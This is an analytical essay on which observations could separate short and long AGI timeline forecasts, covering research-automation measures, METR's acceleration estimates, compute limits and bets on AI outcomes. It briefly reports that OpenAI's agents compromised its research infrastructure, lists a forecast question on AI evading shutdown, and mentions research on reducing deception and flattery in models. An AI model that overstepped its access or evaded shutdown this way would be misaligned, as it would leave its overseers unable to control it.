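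### Why the two sides should expect different things

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he expects AI companies to automate their own research first, making it much faster. The faster research would then produce the new methods that today's AI lacks, and superintelligence would follow while most people outside the companies were still working much as they do now.

AI research is better suited to AI than most work is. A program passes its tests or fails them, and a small training run can return a score within hours, so a model can learn from a huge number of attempts. A lawyer, by contrast, may wait months to find out whether an argument worked. AI companies also don't have to persuade a customer or a regulator before they use a new model on their own code. And faster research would bring forward every later AI ability, including those unrelated to research.

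Someone who expects AGI in the 2040s can accept all of this and still expect progress to stall. On this view, developers improve the skills they can measure, which leaves gaps in skills that are hard to measure, such as choosing a problem, noticing that a messy result matters, or inventing a new concept. If AGI needs new concepts and AI can only refine existing methods, automation will speed up the less important part of research.

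That makes research automation a natural place to look for a separating observation. In 2023, on one reading of the scenario, it was the step that would have raised Erdil's odds of AGI 44-fold. But automation happens gradually. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully. So we need a quantity to track, and people have proposed at least four.

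### The share of code that AI writes

Before Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's code, according to The Decoder. The share has since passed 90%. At the start of 2025, forecasts of this share for mid-2026 might have separated short- and long-timeline forecasters. Now the share can rise by at most ten points, and both groups would be nearly certain that it will stay high. If one group gave that a 99% chance and the other 98%, seeing it stay high would provide only about 0.015 bits of evidence in favor of the first group.

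The share is also a poor measure of how fast research is going. Anthropic reported that its developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa tried to estimate the true gain in a July note for METR (2026), which was marked as his own opinion because some colleagues disagreed. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and can partly make up for a shortage of other work by writing more code, a standard economic formula raises the eightfold increase to the power of one half. Researchers would then be 2.83 times as productive.

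The answer changes if every project needs a fixed amount of code. Even if coding became instant, researchers who spent half their time on it could then at most double the projects they finish, and therefore the code they write. An eightfold increase in code means they are writing more of it per project, and some of it may not be worth much. Redwood Research guessed that engineers whose code was 90% AI-written would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. The difference between a small gain and a nearly threefold one matters a great deal to the dispute about timelines, but the share of code written by AI is compatible with both.

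Counts of AI labour have the same weakness. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. Before June, agents worked fewer total hours than people. But high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote, and people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A reader of Redwood Research's blog called the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure, because a company with AI does different work from one without it.

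### Controlled trials of productivity

A randomised trial avoids some of these problems by comparing the same kind of work with and without AI. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly decided for which tasks they could use AI. The developers had expected AI to make them faster, as Fortune reported, but it made them slower.

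METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They completed more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Effect of AI on time per task | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

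The second trial probably understates the gain, because AI had become too useful for the design to work. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, though the cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also deterred some. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) found speed-ups of 5% to 25% depending on the task and developer, but no reanalysis can include the tasks that developers never submitted.

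METR has considered shorter and better-paid trials, set tasks, and assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI. Any of these would give a more reliable estimate, but I doubt it would do much to separate the two sides. A forecaster who expects AGI in the 2040s can easily believe that programmers will be twice as fast in 2027, and Redwood expected engineering at the leading companies to double in speed while doubting that AGI would arrive that year. Still, the original trial's evidence that AI could slow programmers down was one of Lifland's reasons for moving his median later.

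Surveys are easier to run than trials, but they are prone to the error that the first trial exposed. METR (2026) reported in May that 349 surveyed technical workers thought AI made them about three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. In March, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic employees was that the company's Mythos Preview model raised their output fourfold, but Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

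### Skill at choosing experiments

If AI writes nearly all the code, progress depends more on choosing good experiments, a skill AI researchers call research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures part of this skill with eight open-ended research problems in areas such as selecting training data and fine-tuning existing models. The details of the problems are secret so that no AI can learn the answers beforehand. The AI being tested designs experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI, the same in every run, writes the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours on a single H100, a chip widely used to train AI.

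The comparison group was 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two of them tried each problem under the same limits, with the same AI writing their code. Jaffe and Sherburn kept the best human score, and a model that reaches that score in half the computing time gets a multiplier of 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost of an expert. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

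Early-date and late-date forecasters might disagree about whether that faster trend will last. The best model a year after Opus 5.5 should score about 37 if it does, or about 4 if the older trend returns. That gap is far wider than most benchmarks could produce in a year, and Jaffe and Sherburn could rerun the test to see which figure was closer.

However, the quality of the models' final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two measures can diverge because scores tend to flatten late in a run, so a slightly better researcher may reach the expert's final score many hours sooner. A forecaster with a long timeline could reasonably say that final results matter more.

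Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas by having an AI compare 540 of the models' submissions with the published literature. It found no wholly new component in any of them. The experts' submissions contained none either, so the result is only weak evidence that AI can do no more than refine what exists. People rarely invent a method in 40 hours of computing time, so a longer test is needed to settle the question.

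The problems were also unusually well defined. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with so few problems this could be chance. Every model worked on a problem that somebody else had chosen.

AI looks much weaker at deciding what is worth studying. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety proposals, for 92 pairs that experienced researchers had judged. The best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human and 50% for random guessing. These scores measure agreement with experts, who may be wrong, whereas TasteVal uses the results of experiments that were run.

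The same division appears in Anthropic's work on automated alignment researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten faults, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But people had already identified the faults and found ways to measure them, which is often the hard part. A late-date forecaster should expect agents to keep outperforming people on problems like these but to keep failing when nobody has defined the problem, as when reviewers rejected both papers that agents wrote for Kirgis and Kapoor.

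### The pace of progress itself

All three measures are inputs to research, but the two sides disagree about the output, meaning how quickly AI improves and how much of that speed comes from AI itself. Ideally we would measure algorithmic progress, the improvement that comes from better methods rather than more computing power. The closest public attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

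METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. The staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main calculation, which used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4.

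METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the extra speed in October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The table calculates the speed-up attributable to AI by adding AI's share of the extra speed to a normal pace of 1, so the result depends heavily on both the amount of extra speed and AI's share of it.

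| How much faster progress is | If AI caused 80% of the extra speed | If AI caused 50% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times, counting all developers' models | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 times, counting only Anthropic's | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 2.8 times, the top of METR's range | 2.4 | 1.9 |

The AI Futures Project moved its dates using the 1.7. At 1.2 or 1.3, it would have had much less reason to.

A doubling in pace isn't conclusive, because one has happened before without much help from AI. Epoch AI found that the best ECI scores began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers started building reasoning models. Something similar could explain part of the new acceleration, and METR itself thought causes other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025. Earlier in 2026, Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the impressive Mythos model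 was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute.

The pace of progress still best separates the two sides, because their forecasts for it diverge so quickly. Suppose AI took a year to double the pace. If the next doubling requires the same amount of progress, it will take six months, because progress is now twice as fast. The one after that will take three months, and if the pattern continues, all the doublings after the first will fit within a single year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that a naive extrapolation of this kind implies superintelligence within a year.

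Suppose instead that ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of the pace requires twice as much progress as the last. Each doubling then takes a full year, and the pace reaches four times normal in late 2027 and eight times in late 2028. If computing power or originality limits progress, the pace stays near twice normal. These three cases are hard to tell apart in November 2026 but should be easy to distinguish a year later.

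If an early-date forecaster gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2027 AI would be progressing at least four times as fast, and a late-date forecaster gave 10%, a yes would provide 2.6 bits of evidence for the early view and a no would provide 1.2 bits for the late one. The expected evidence is 1.1 bits if the early view is right, about twenty times as much as from the Olympiad bet. These probabilities are invented, and the forecasters would have to supply their own.

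### Whether computing power will cap the gain

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a company can't speed up research indefinitely by adding more AI researchers. OpenAI says computing power limits progress, and that this limit may become more important as other bottlenecks disappear.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, applies this to METR's estimate. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

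(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With no extra compute, ten times as much labour would make progress about 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times as much would make it about 12.6 times as fast. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute. Some of the acceleration that METR credits to AI would then come from the extra compute, and he estimates that AI's own share is below 50%. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli is concerned with compute for experiments.

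If he is right, AI research can't set off an intelligence explosion on its own, because that would require research to speed up over months, while chip supplies grow over years. That would favour a later date, though the formula alone doesn't limit the pace. Erdil's version of the objection is stricter, since he expects even a tenfold increase in researchers to run short of compute soon.

The main reply is that better researchers waste less compute. A TasteVal multiplier of 2 means reaching the same result in half the time on the same chip. Jaffe and Sherburn put their measured trend into the AI Futures Project's model, using Kokotajlo's settings from August. With the trend included, better taste alone made each doubling of research speed come faster than the one before in 88% of simulations, up from 51%. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

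They also tried a model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, in which progress sustains itself if each extra ECI point adds more than about 17% to effective research effort. The productivity gains that companies report would add only about 9%. Better taste would make each hour of experimental compute go about 16% further. With full automation, that is enough for self-sustaining progress under most of the values that Cunningham's group considers plausible for the return on better researchers. If people still receive a third of research spending, it is enough only for the upper half of those values, and for none of them once experiments take up more than about 30% of spending. Whether progress explodes or improves steadily could therefore depend on the last human bottlenecks.

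Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations. The extrapolations rest on less than a year of the faster trend, measured on eight problems that each fit on one chip, and on the assumption that AI is getting better at choosing problems just as quickly. I think the compute objection survives, but it can be tested. If compute is the limit, progress should slow when a company stops increasing its AI researchers' compute.

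### Whether outsiders will see it

AI companies hold much of the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say how much they depended on redacted material, but a sceptical reader can't check the reasoning.

In the public version of an earlier report, released in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and that the private version also called a true figure above two plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's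 early warning threshold.

Outsiders can gather some evidence without relying on what companies choose to share. Jaffe and Sherburn haven't published TasteVal's problems, but they can run it on any released model, and anyone can calculate the ECI from public scores. Both would miss a model that a company kept for its own use, which is the kind that would matter most. OpenAI says companies should have to report publicly on their progress towards self-improvement. Regular outside assessments with a fixed method would turn METR's one estimate into a series, which the two sides need because they disagree about the trend.

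### Research without the rest of the economy

Tadepalli's other objection was that AI could automate AI research and still take many years to master fields where data is slow to collect. Kokotajlo accepts that today's methods have this problem. He expects automated researchers to solve it by finding methods that let AI learn a job from as little experience as a person needs.

Both of these views expect AI research to be automated, so seeing that happen would not separate them. They need a second observation. If AI research had run at ten times its normal speed for a year, and the resulting models still needed vast amounts of data to learn an unfamiliar office job, Tadepalli would have been right about the harder half of the problem. Research automation would count against forecasters whose late dates depend on AI research being hard to automate, so late-date forecasters should explain in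 advance which kind they are.

### How much warning the signal would give

On the fastest of the three paths above, the pace would rise from two to four times normal in six months, then to eight times normal in another three. METR's assessment took eleven weeks, so its findings could be badly out of date by publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks events are already several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

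The pace of AI research is visible well before full automation, so forecasters don't have to wait for an AI that can run a laboratory. In October 2026, METR found that AI was mainly helping human researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without them, although Globaia reports that researchers saw "signs of life". A forecaster who had expected AI to have no measurable effect on research before 2030 already has some evidence against that view, even though AGI has not arrived. Forecasters would get the least warning if short timelines are right, whereas long timelines would give them years to watch the pace level off.

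### Values and dates that would favour each view

Anthropic has set the most concrete threshold. As Cotra explains, Anthropic's safety policy defines dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI plausibly causing the speedup. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this definition. Cotra, who now works at METR but didn't take part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic already has.

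| Value | Date | Who set it | What it would favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress twice the fastest rate before AI helped, with AI plausibly the cause | None | Anthropic | Early dates, but perhaps already met |
| A superhuman AI researcher | Median of February 2027 or somewhat later | AI Futures Project | Early dates if met, later ones if 2027 ends without it |
| An automated AI researcher working under human supervision | March 2028 | OpenAI | Early dates, if it also speeds up progress |
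| Algorithmic progress ten times as fast for a few months, with compute no more than doubled | 2035 | Erdil, who gave it about 10% in 2025 | Early dates, strongly |
| A TasteVal multiplier near 37 or near 4 | Autumn 2027 | Calculated from Jaffe and Sherburn's two trends | Early dates if near 37, later ones if near 4 |

Erdil's threshold is the best worded because it is based on the pace of progress, accounts for extra compute and requires the speed-up to last. Its weakness is the deadline. A tenfold speed-up might come only months before AGI, so its absence in 2027 or 2028 would be little evidence against anyone's forecast. A smaller speed-up with an earlier deadline would be more useful.

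The calculations above suggest looking at how much AI is speeding up AI progress by the end of 2027. A speedup of at least four times, while research compute has no more than doubled, should favour early dates. If the speedup is still about two times despite better models and more compute, that should favour late ones. A result of around three would be hard to interpret, since METR said it wouldn't have been surprised if its own estimate of two had really been 1.3 or 3.

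The forecasters would also have to agree on what to do if companies slow down on purpose. OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026 after its agents compromised its research infrastructure, and the computing time it used for reinforcement learning fell sharply. A longer pause in 2027 could hold the pace near two for reasons unrelated to AI's capabilities.

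## Why near-term forecasts coincide: the cases compared

The table compares ten of the many near-term questions that people who disagree about AGI have put to each other since 2021. One of the most recent is an August 2026 bet on whether AI will bring explosive economic growth by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and the economist Benjamin Moll worked out the terms in public on X, and *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets them out.

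When the two sides gave an event different probabilities, its row lists the side with the higher one first. The first number is the evidence, in bits, for that side if the event happens, and the second is the evidence for the other side if it doesn't.

| Who and when | Event | Deadline | Probabilities | Bits if yes / if no | Did it test the source of the disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021 | Automated proof of the Riemann hypothesis before sustained 7% world growth | None | Roughly 40–65% and 33% | 0.3–1.0 / 0.2–0.9 | Partly: takeoff, not dates |
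| Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2022 | AI wins Olympiad gold | July 2025 | 16% and 8% | 1.0 / 0.1 | No |
| Helm-Burger and Barnett, 2022 | At least two of seven milestones | End of 2029 | Over 75% and over 50% | Under 1 / unknown | No |
| AI experts and superforecasters, 2022 | AI wins Olympiad gold | July 2025 | 8.6% and 2.3% | 1.9 / 0.1 | No |
| Kokotajlo and Erdil, 2023 | AGI | 2027 | 50% and 6% | 3.1 / 0.9 | Yes, but a yes comes too late |
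| Concerned group and sceptics, 2023 | Evaluators find that AI can replicate and evade shutdown | End of 2030 | 25% and 1% | 4.6 / 0.4 | Slightly |
| Brundage and Marcus, 2024 | AI can do eight of ten tasks | End of 2027 | About 91% and not stated | About 3 / 3 if Marcus gave 10% | Mostly |
| *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, 2025 | AI is still unreliable at booking a flight | End of 2029 | Neither side would be very surprised | Unknown, probably small | No |
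| Kokotajlo and Erdil, 2026 | Intelligence explosion | End of 2028 | Over 50% and about 20% | Over 1.3 / over 0.7 | Yes, but a yes comes too late |
| MacAskill and Moll, 2026 | US output per person rises 15% in a year | End of 2033 | Over 20% and under 20% | Unknown | Largely |

Kokotajlo and Erdil asked directly about AGI and an intelligence explosion, but neither question could be answered yes until AGI arrived or shortly before. Most of the other questions measured something else, or got similar answers from both sides. Several explanations are possible, and each fits some rows much better than others.

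### Extending the same trend

When a benchmark score or a company's revenue has grown steadily, a sensible forecaster extends the trend for another year, whatever they expect of 2040. This accounts for much of the trouble Christiano and Yudkowsky had naming observations that would separate their views. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey also fits this explanation. The public and the experts nearly agreed on what METR's time horizon would be at the end of the year, but not on when it would reach eight hours.

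A forecaster who extends a trend may also hide how badly their theory did before the trend was known. Suppose one theory implied that time horizons would double every four months and another implied every twelve, and three years of data then showed them doubling every seven. Both theorists would now forecast a doubling every seven months. The data may be strong evidence against one of the theories, but nobody can score either theory because neither theorist wrote down a forecast beforehand.

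Yudkowsky suggested a way round this in a 2021 discussion with Christiano and Cotra. He thought betting would be easier if he and Christiano couldn't look at graphs over time and had to forecast from a couple of early values, such as those for 2010 and 2011. But he realised that they would also have to know little about the field, which rules out most people who would want to make such a bet.

Both men in the Olympiad bet thought a gold medal was unlikely. Shared trends don't explain this agreement, because theorem proving had almost no trend to extend in 2021.

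### How much is enough, and where the curve bends

Two forecasters can expect the same trend and still disagree about when it will lead to AGI. Suppose they both expect some ability to double every year from a starting level of 1, but one thinks AGI needs a level of 100 and the other 100,000. The first expects AGI in just under seven years and the second in just under seventeen. Until the seventh year, every measurement of that ability will fit both forecasts equally well.

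Kokotajlo made this kind of change in early 2026, when he cut the time horizon he thought AI would need to automate coding from three years to one. With horizons doubling every four months, this moved his date for automated coding about six months earlier without changing his forecast for the horizons.

Forecasters may also expect the curve to bend in different places. Suppose one expects the ability to keep doubling every year, so that it reaches 2^*t* after *t* years. Another expects the same early growth but a ceiling of 1,000. Their forecast is a logistic curve, which rises almost exponentially at first and then levels off:

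1,000 × 2^*t* ÷ (999 + 2^*t*)

The last column shows how much evidence a measurement in that year would provide on average if measurements are typically off by about 10%. It equals the square of the difference between the natural logarithms of the two forecasts, divided by twice the square of the error, then divided by 0.69 to convert to bits.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Shortfall | Expected bits |
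|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3.99 | 0.3% | 0.0006 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 1.5% | 0.02 |
| 6 | 64 | 60.2 | 6% | 0.3 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 20% | 3.7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 51% | 36 |

Yearly measurements over the first five years would together provide less than a tenth of a bit of evidence, while the eighth year's measurement alone would provide 3.7 bits. If AGI needs a level of 2,000, the first forecaster expects it in year 11 and the second expects it never to arrive. They would have almost nothing to bet on for about the first half of those 11 years.

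Real measurements are much noisier. METR's 95% range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which implies more than six times the error in the table. With errors that large, the eighth measurement would provide only 0.09 bits and the tenth 0.9. Real forecasters also have to estimate the growth rate and the ceiling from the data, which makes the curves even harder to tell apart.

Christiano and Yudkowsky were describing the same AI systems but disagreed about where AI was on its curve. Yudkowsky compared AGI to the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which flew when earlier machines hadn't, and he doubted that anyone could have predicted it by studying the travel industry. Cotra replied that, on Christiano's view, the AI equivalent of the first flight had already happened and, like the original, hadn't mattered much at first.

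This explanation fits the joint statement of 2025 best, because its authors disagreed mainly about what happens once AI research no longer needs people. It fits Erdil's revenue forecast less well, because he expected growth to slow noticeably with each doubling, and people can check for a slowdown that early.

### Broad forecasts overlap

Forecasts of AGI's date can also be so broad that no question about the date would separate them by much. In 2023, Kokotajlo's median was 4 years and Cotra's was 13. If each forecast is simplified to a constant yearly chance of AGI, they differ more on whether AGI will arrive within 9.8 years than on any other question about its date. The probability is 82% in Kokotajlo's simplified forecast and 41% in Cotra's. For arrival within one year, the probabilities are 16% and 5%.

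The total variation distance between two forecasts is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event. With Erdil's median of 40 years in place of Cotra's, that distance is 70 percentage points, but the question with this gap takes almost 15 years to settle.

Overlap explains much of the 2023 dialogue, in which Cotra and Kokotajlo found they were about one bit apart. It explains less of the 2025 workshop, where the two sides found no strong disagreement about the near future even though their dates for strong AGI were decades apart.

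### Permitting an outcome isn't predicting it

Yudkowsky said that he and Christiano each thought their own view did a great job of "permitting the present-day world". Yudkowsky's view was compatible with a wide range of events, including a company spending $50 billion on one model years before the end of the world.

But two views can both allow an outcome and give it very different probabilities. If Christiano had given 50% to a trend continuing and Yudkowsky had spread his probability so widely that he gave it 20%, its continuation would have been 1.3 bits of evidence for Christiano's view, even though Yudkowsky could truthfully have said that he wasn't surprised.

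The same may be true of the flight-booking forecast in the joint statement. If one side gave failure a 60% chance and the other gave it 30%, a failure wouldn't surprise either side much, but it would provide one bit of evidence. So this explanation accounts better for why forecasters feel that nothing has counted against them than for why evidence is scarce. They could recover some of that evidence by giving probabilities.

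### Questions that miss the dispute

Forecasters often choose questions because a judge can settle them easily, and these questions may have little to do with the disagreement. This happened with the Olympiad and with the multiple-choice test in Barnett and Besiroglu's list. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's long search for cruxes found little that would bring its two groups closer together.

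Marcus and Brundage chose tasks much closer to what they disagreed about, but had to leave much to the judges. MacAskill and Moll avoided most of this trade-off because statisticians already measure what they disagree about. Their bet uses official US output per person, adjusted for inflation. MacAskill's side wins if output per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest quarterly figure recorded up to a year earlier.

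Comparing output with the previous peak excludes a rebound from a recession, as Yudkowsky had wanted in 2021. The population figure counts only humans, even if official statistics someday include AI systems. If growth comes out between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties will wait for the government's third estimate.

It is still unclear from the terms how far apart the two sides are. MacAskill's side stakes one dollar for every four from Moll's, so it expects to profit if it puts the probability of fast growth above 20%, and Moll's side expects to profit if it puts it below that. If their actual probabilities are 21% and 19%, the outcome will be almost no evidence for either side. If they are 40% and 5%, fast growth would be three bits of evidence for MacAskill's side, and its absence about 0.7 bits for Moll's. The bet could also stay open until early 2034, by which time some of the forecasters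 in the table expect AGI to have existed for years.

### Adding up the evidence

A standard result in information theory shows how much evidence small differences between forecasts can add up to over time. For any two forecasts *P* and *Q*, the relative entropy, D(*P* ‖ *Q*), is the expected evidence for *P* over *Q* if *P* is right. It is the sum of *P*(*x*) × log₂(*P*(*x*) ÷ *Q*(*x*)) over all outcomes *x*.

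MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* gives the chain rule for a series of observations *X*₁ to *Xₙ*, and lecture notes from Princeton University prove the version for two. For three years of observations, it becomes

D(all three years) = D(year 1) + D(year 2, given year 1) + D(year 3, given years 1 and 2)

The last two terms are averages over what could have happened by then, weighted by *P*'s probabilities. The rule holds because a forecast's probability for a whole history is its probability for the first year, times its probability for the second year given the first, and so on. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum.

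No term can be negative, and a term is zero only if the two forecasts agree about that year. So if two forecasters agree about every year of a decade, that decade gives no evidence for either over the other, even if one expects AGI in the eleventh year and the other in the next century. If they differ enough to expect 0.05 bits of evidence a year, they can expect half a bit over ten years, which would move a reader who began at 25% to only 32%.

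The rule also prevents double counting. If two benchmarks always rise and fall together, both forecasters know the second result once they have seen the first, so the second gives no further evidence for either forecast.

However, forecasters can agree on every question separately and still disagree about how the outcomes are related. Suppose two people give a 50% chance that AI will automate most coding by 2028, and a 50% chance that it will be a reliable shopping assistant by then. One thinks both depend on the same progress, so either both will happen or neither will, while the other thinks the two are independent.

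The two people agree completely about each event separately but disagree about the combination. If the first person is right, seeing the joint result provides one bit of evidence on average. If the second is right, there is a 50% chance that one event happens without the other, which the first person thought impossible.

Some of the more promising questions in the table and the dialogues are about which of two events will come first. Christiano and Yudkowsky considered whether a famous proof would come before fast growth, and Cotra and Kokotajlo disagreed about whether a useful assistant must come before superintelligence. Forecasters who say they agree about the next few years may have compared only their forecasts for each event separately.

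### What the merging theorem adds

The chain rule doesn't determine whether two people who start far apart will come to agree, but in 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that they will under one condition, as QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains. Suppose Alice gives some probability to everything that Bob considers possible. Then Bob should be certain that Alice's forecasts will approach his as both see more of the same data. If Bob also gives some probability to everything that Alice considers possible, both should be certain that their forecasts will converge.

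The theorem covers their forecasts of the entire future, not only of the next observation. The total variation distance between the forecasts shrinks towards zero, so the forecasters eventually give nearly the same probability to every event, however distant.

But this can take a long time, and forecasts of the next observation can agree much sooner. QuantEcon simulates two people watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. At first, one expects heads 11% of the time and the other 89%. After 600 flips, their forecasts for the next flip are only about one percentage point apart, but the distance between their forecasts of the whole future is still 0.23. They could therefore still find a question about the coin's long-run share of heads on which they differ by 23 points. Halving that distance would take about four times as many flips. (Strictly, a related theorem covers a coin with a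 fixed bias.)

The total evidence is also limited. In the simulation, the first 600 flips provide about 5.9 bits in favour of the person who expected more heads, and the total would settle at about 6.2 bits if the flips continued forever. As the two people's forecasts converge, new flips stop providing evidence about which of them had the better starting view.

AI forecasters are worse off than the coin watchers because they get few independent observations each year, and the relevant series ends when AGI arrives. The theorem guarantees agreement only in the limit, so it gives no reason to expect agreement by 2030.

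Its condition can also fail, as when one person is certain that AI will someday do all human work and another is certain that it never will. They may agree about every finite stretch of data and never come closer on that question. Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil aren't in this position, since each gave some probability to both early and late dates.

### Why winners may be unable to collect

A bet on when AGI will arrive would test the disagreement directly, but winning may be of little use to the person who bets on an early date. Nobody can pay or collect if AGI kills everyone, and the winnings may hardly matter if it makes everyone rich. *You can't really bet on doom* points out that someone who is mostly right can also lose a bet because of timing. For example, a person who bets on collapse by 2030 loses if it comes in 2032.

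The best-known solution is payment in advance. The person who expects survival pays now, and the other repays a larger sum if the world still exists at the deadline. Caplan (2017) announced such a bet with Yudkowsky. In 2024, Vasco Grilo made a much larger one with Greg Colbourn, who expected AGI within five years and thought it would probably kill everyone. Grilo had given most of his donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but had come to think animal welfare was a better cause, and he made the bet so that he could give more to it. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* gives the terms. Colbourn then accepted another bet, which Caplan (2026) describes in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*.

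| Bet | Paid in advance | Repaid on survival, plus inflation | Time | Equivalent yearly interest above inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 13 years | 5.5% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.7 years | 21% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | Under 4 years | Over 19% |

The last column shows the main weakness of these bets. An ordinary loan also goes unpaid if everybody dies, so someone who expects extinction should choose the cheaper of the bet and the loan, however likely they think extinction is. Commenters told Colbourn that he could do better by borrowing. He answered that banks wouldn't lend to him without a steady income, and that loans backed by his cryptocurrency cost about 10% and carried other risks. But his main reason for betting was to show that he was serious, and he thought the money would do more good in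 2024 than later. The advance went to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to stop AI development.

That makes it hard to infer a bettor's belief from the terms. If Colbourn valued money equally now and later, he would break even at a 50% chance of extinction, which was about the probability he gave. Someone who valued the publicity could accept the same terms at a much lower probability.

Lenders also have to trust the borrower. Colbourn offered his house as security, but had heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce such a contract. If he set aside the €20,000 to guarantee repayment, he would have less money to spend than before the bet, which defeats the purpose of paying him in advance. The more strongly someone expects the world to end, the less reason they have to save for repayment. Grilo expected to get 90% of the potential benefit and needed only 60% for the bet to be worthwhile.

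A bet on extinction also depends on both when AGI arrives and how dangerous it is. If humanity survives to the end of 2027, that will be about one bit of evidence for Grilo's view over Colbourn's, but it won't show whether Colbourn was wrong about when AGI would arrive or about what it would do.

### Paying with something else, or settling earlier

Kokotajlo wanted knowledge and help before AGI more than he wanted money. In *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?* (2020), he suggested paying someone with a longer timeline to promise that, if they later came to agree with him, they would publicly admit he had been right. He saw that the deal would give the other person a reason not to admit it. He also suggested paying for two-hour recorded conversations about timelines. Rohin Shah was willing to sell his time for $1,000 an hour, but doubted that either would change their mind much.

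Kokotajlo's most original suggestion was to trade labour. The other person would spend part of their working hours for five years on projects he chose, and then for the rest of his life he would spend the same share of his hours on projects they chose. Kokotajlo would get help while it could still make a difference, and the other person would get help in return if there was a long future. Shah rejected the trade because he thought he could easily have 10 to 100 times less impact working on research he didn't find promising. Kokotajlo agreed with the objection.

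People can also bet on something that should happen before AGI makes payment difficult, as *You can't really bet on doom* recommends. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes Caplan's $5,000 bet with Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, on whether the world economy will change dramatically, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. Karnofsky wins if Caplan finds it plausible that this has happened, so the bet relies on Caplan's honesty. Its deadline is also too distant to help anyone decide between AGI in 2030 and AGI in 2040.

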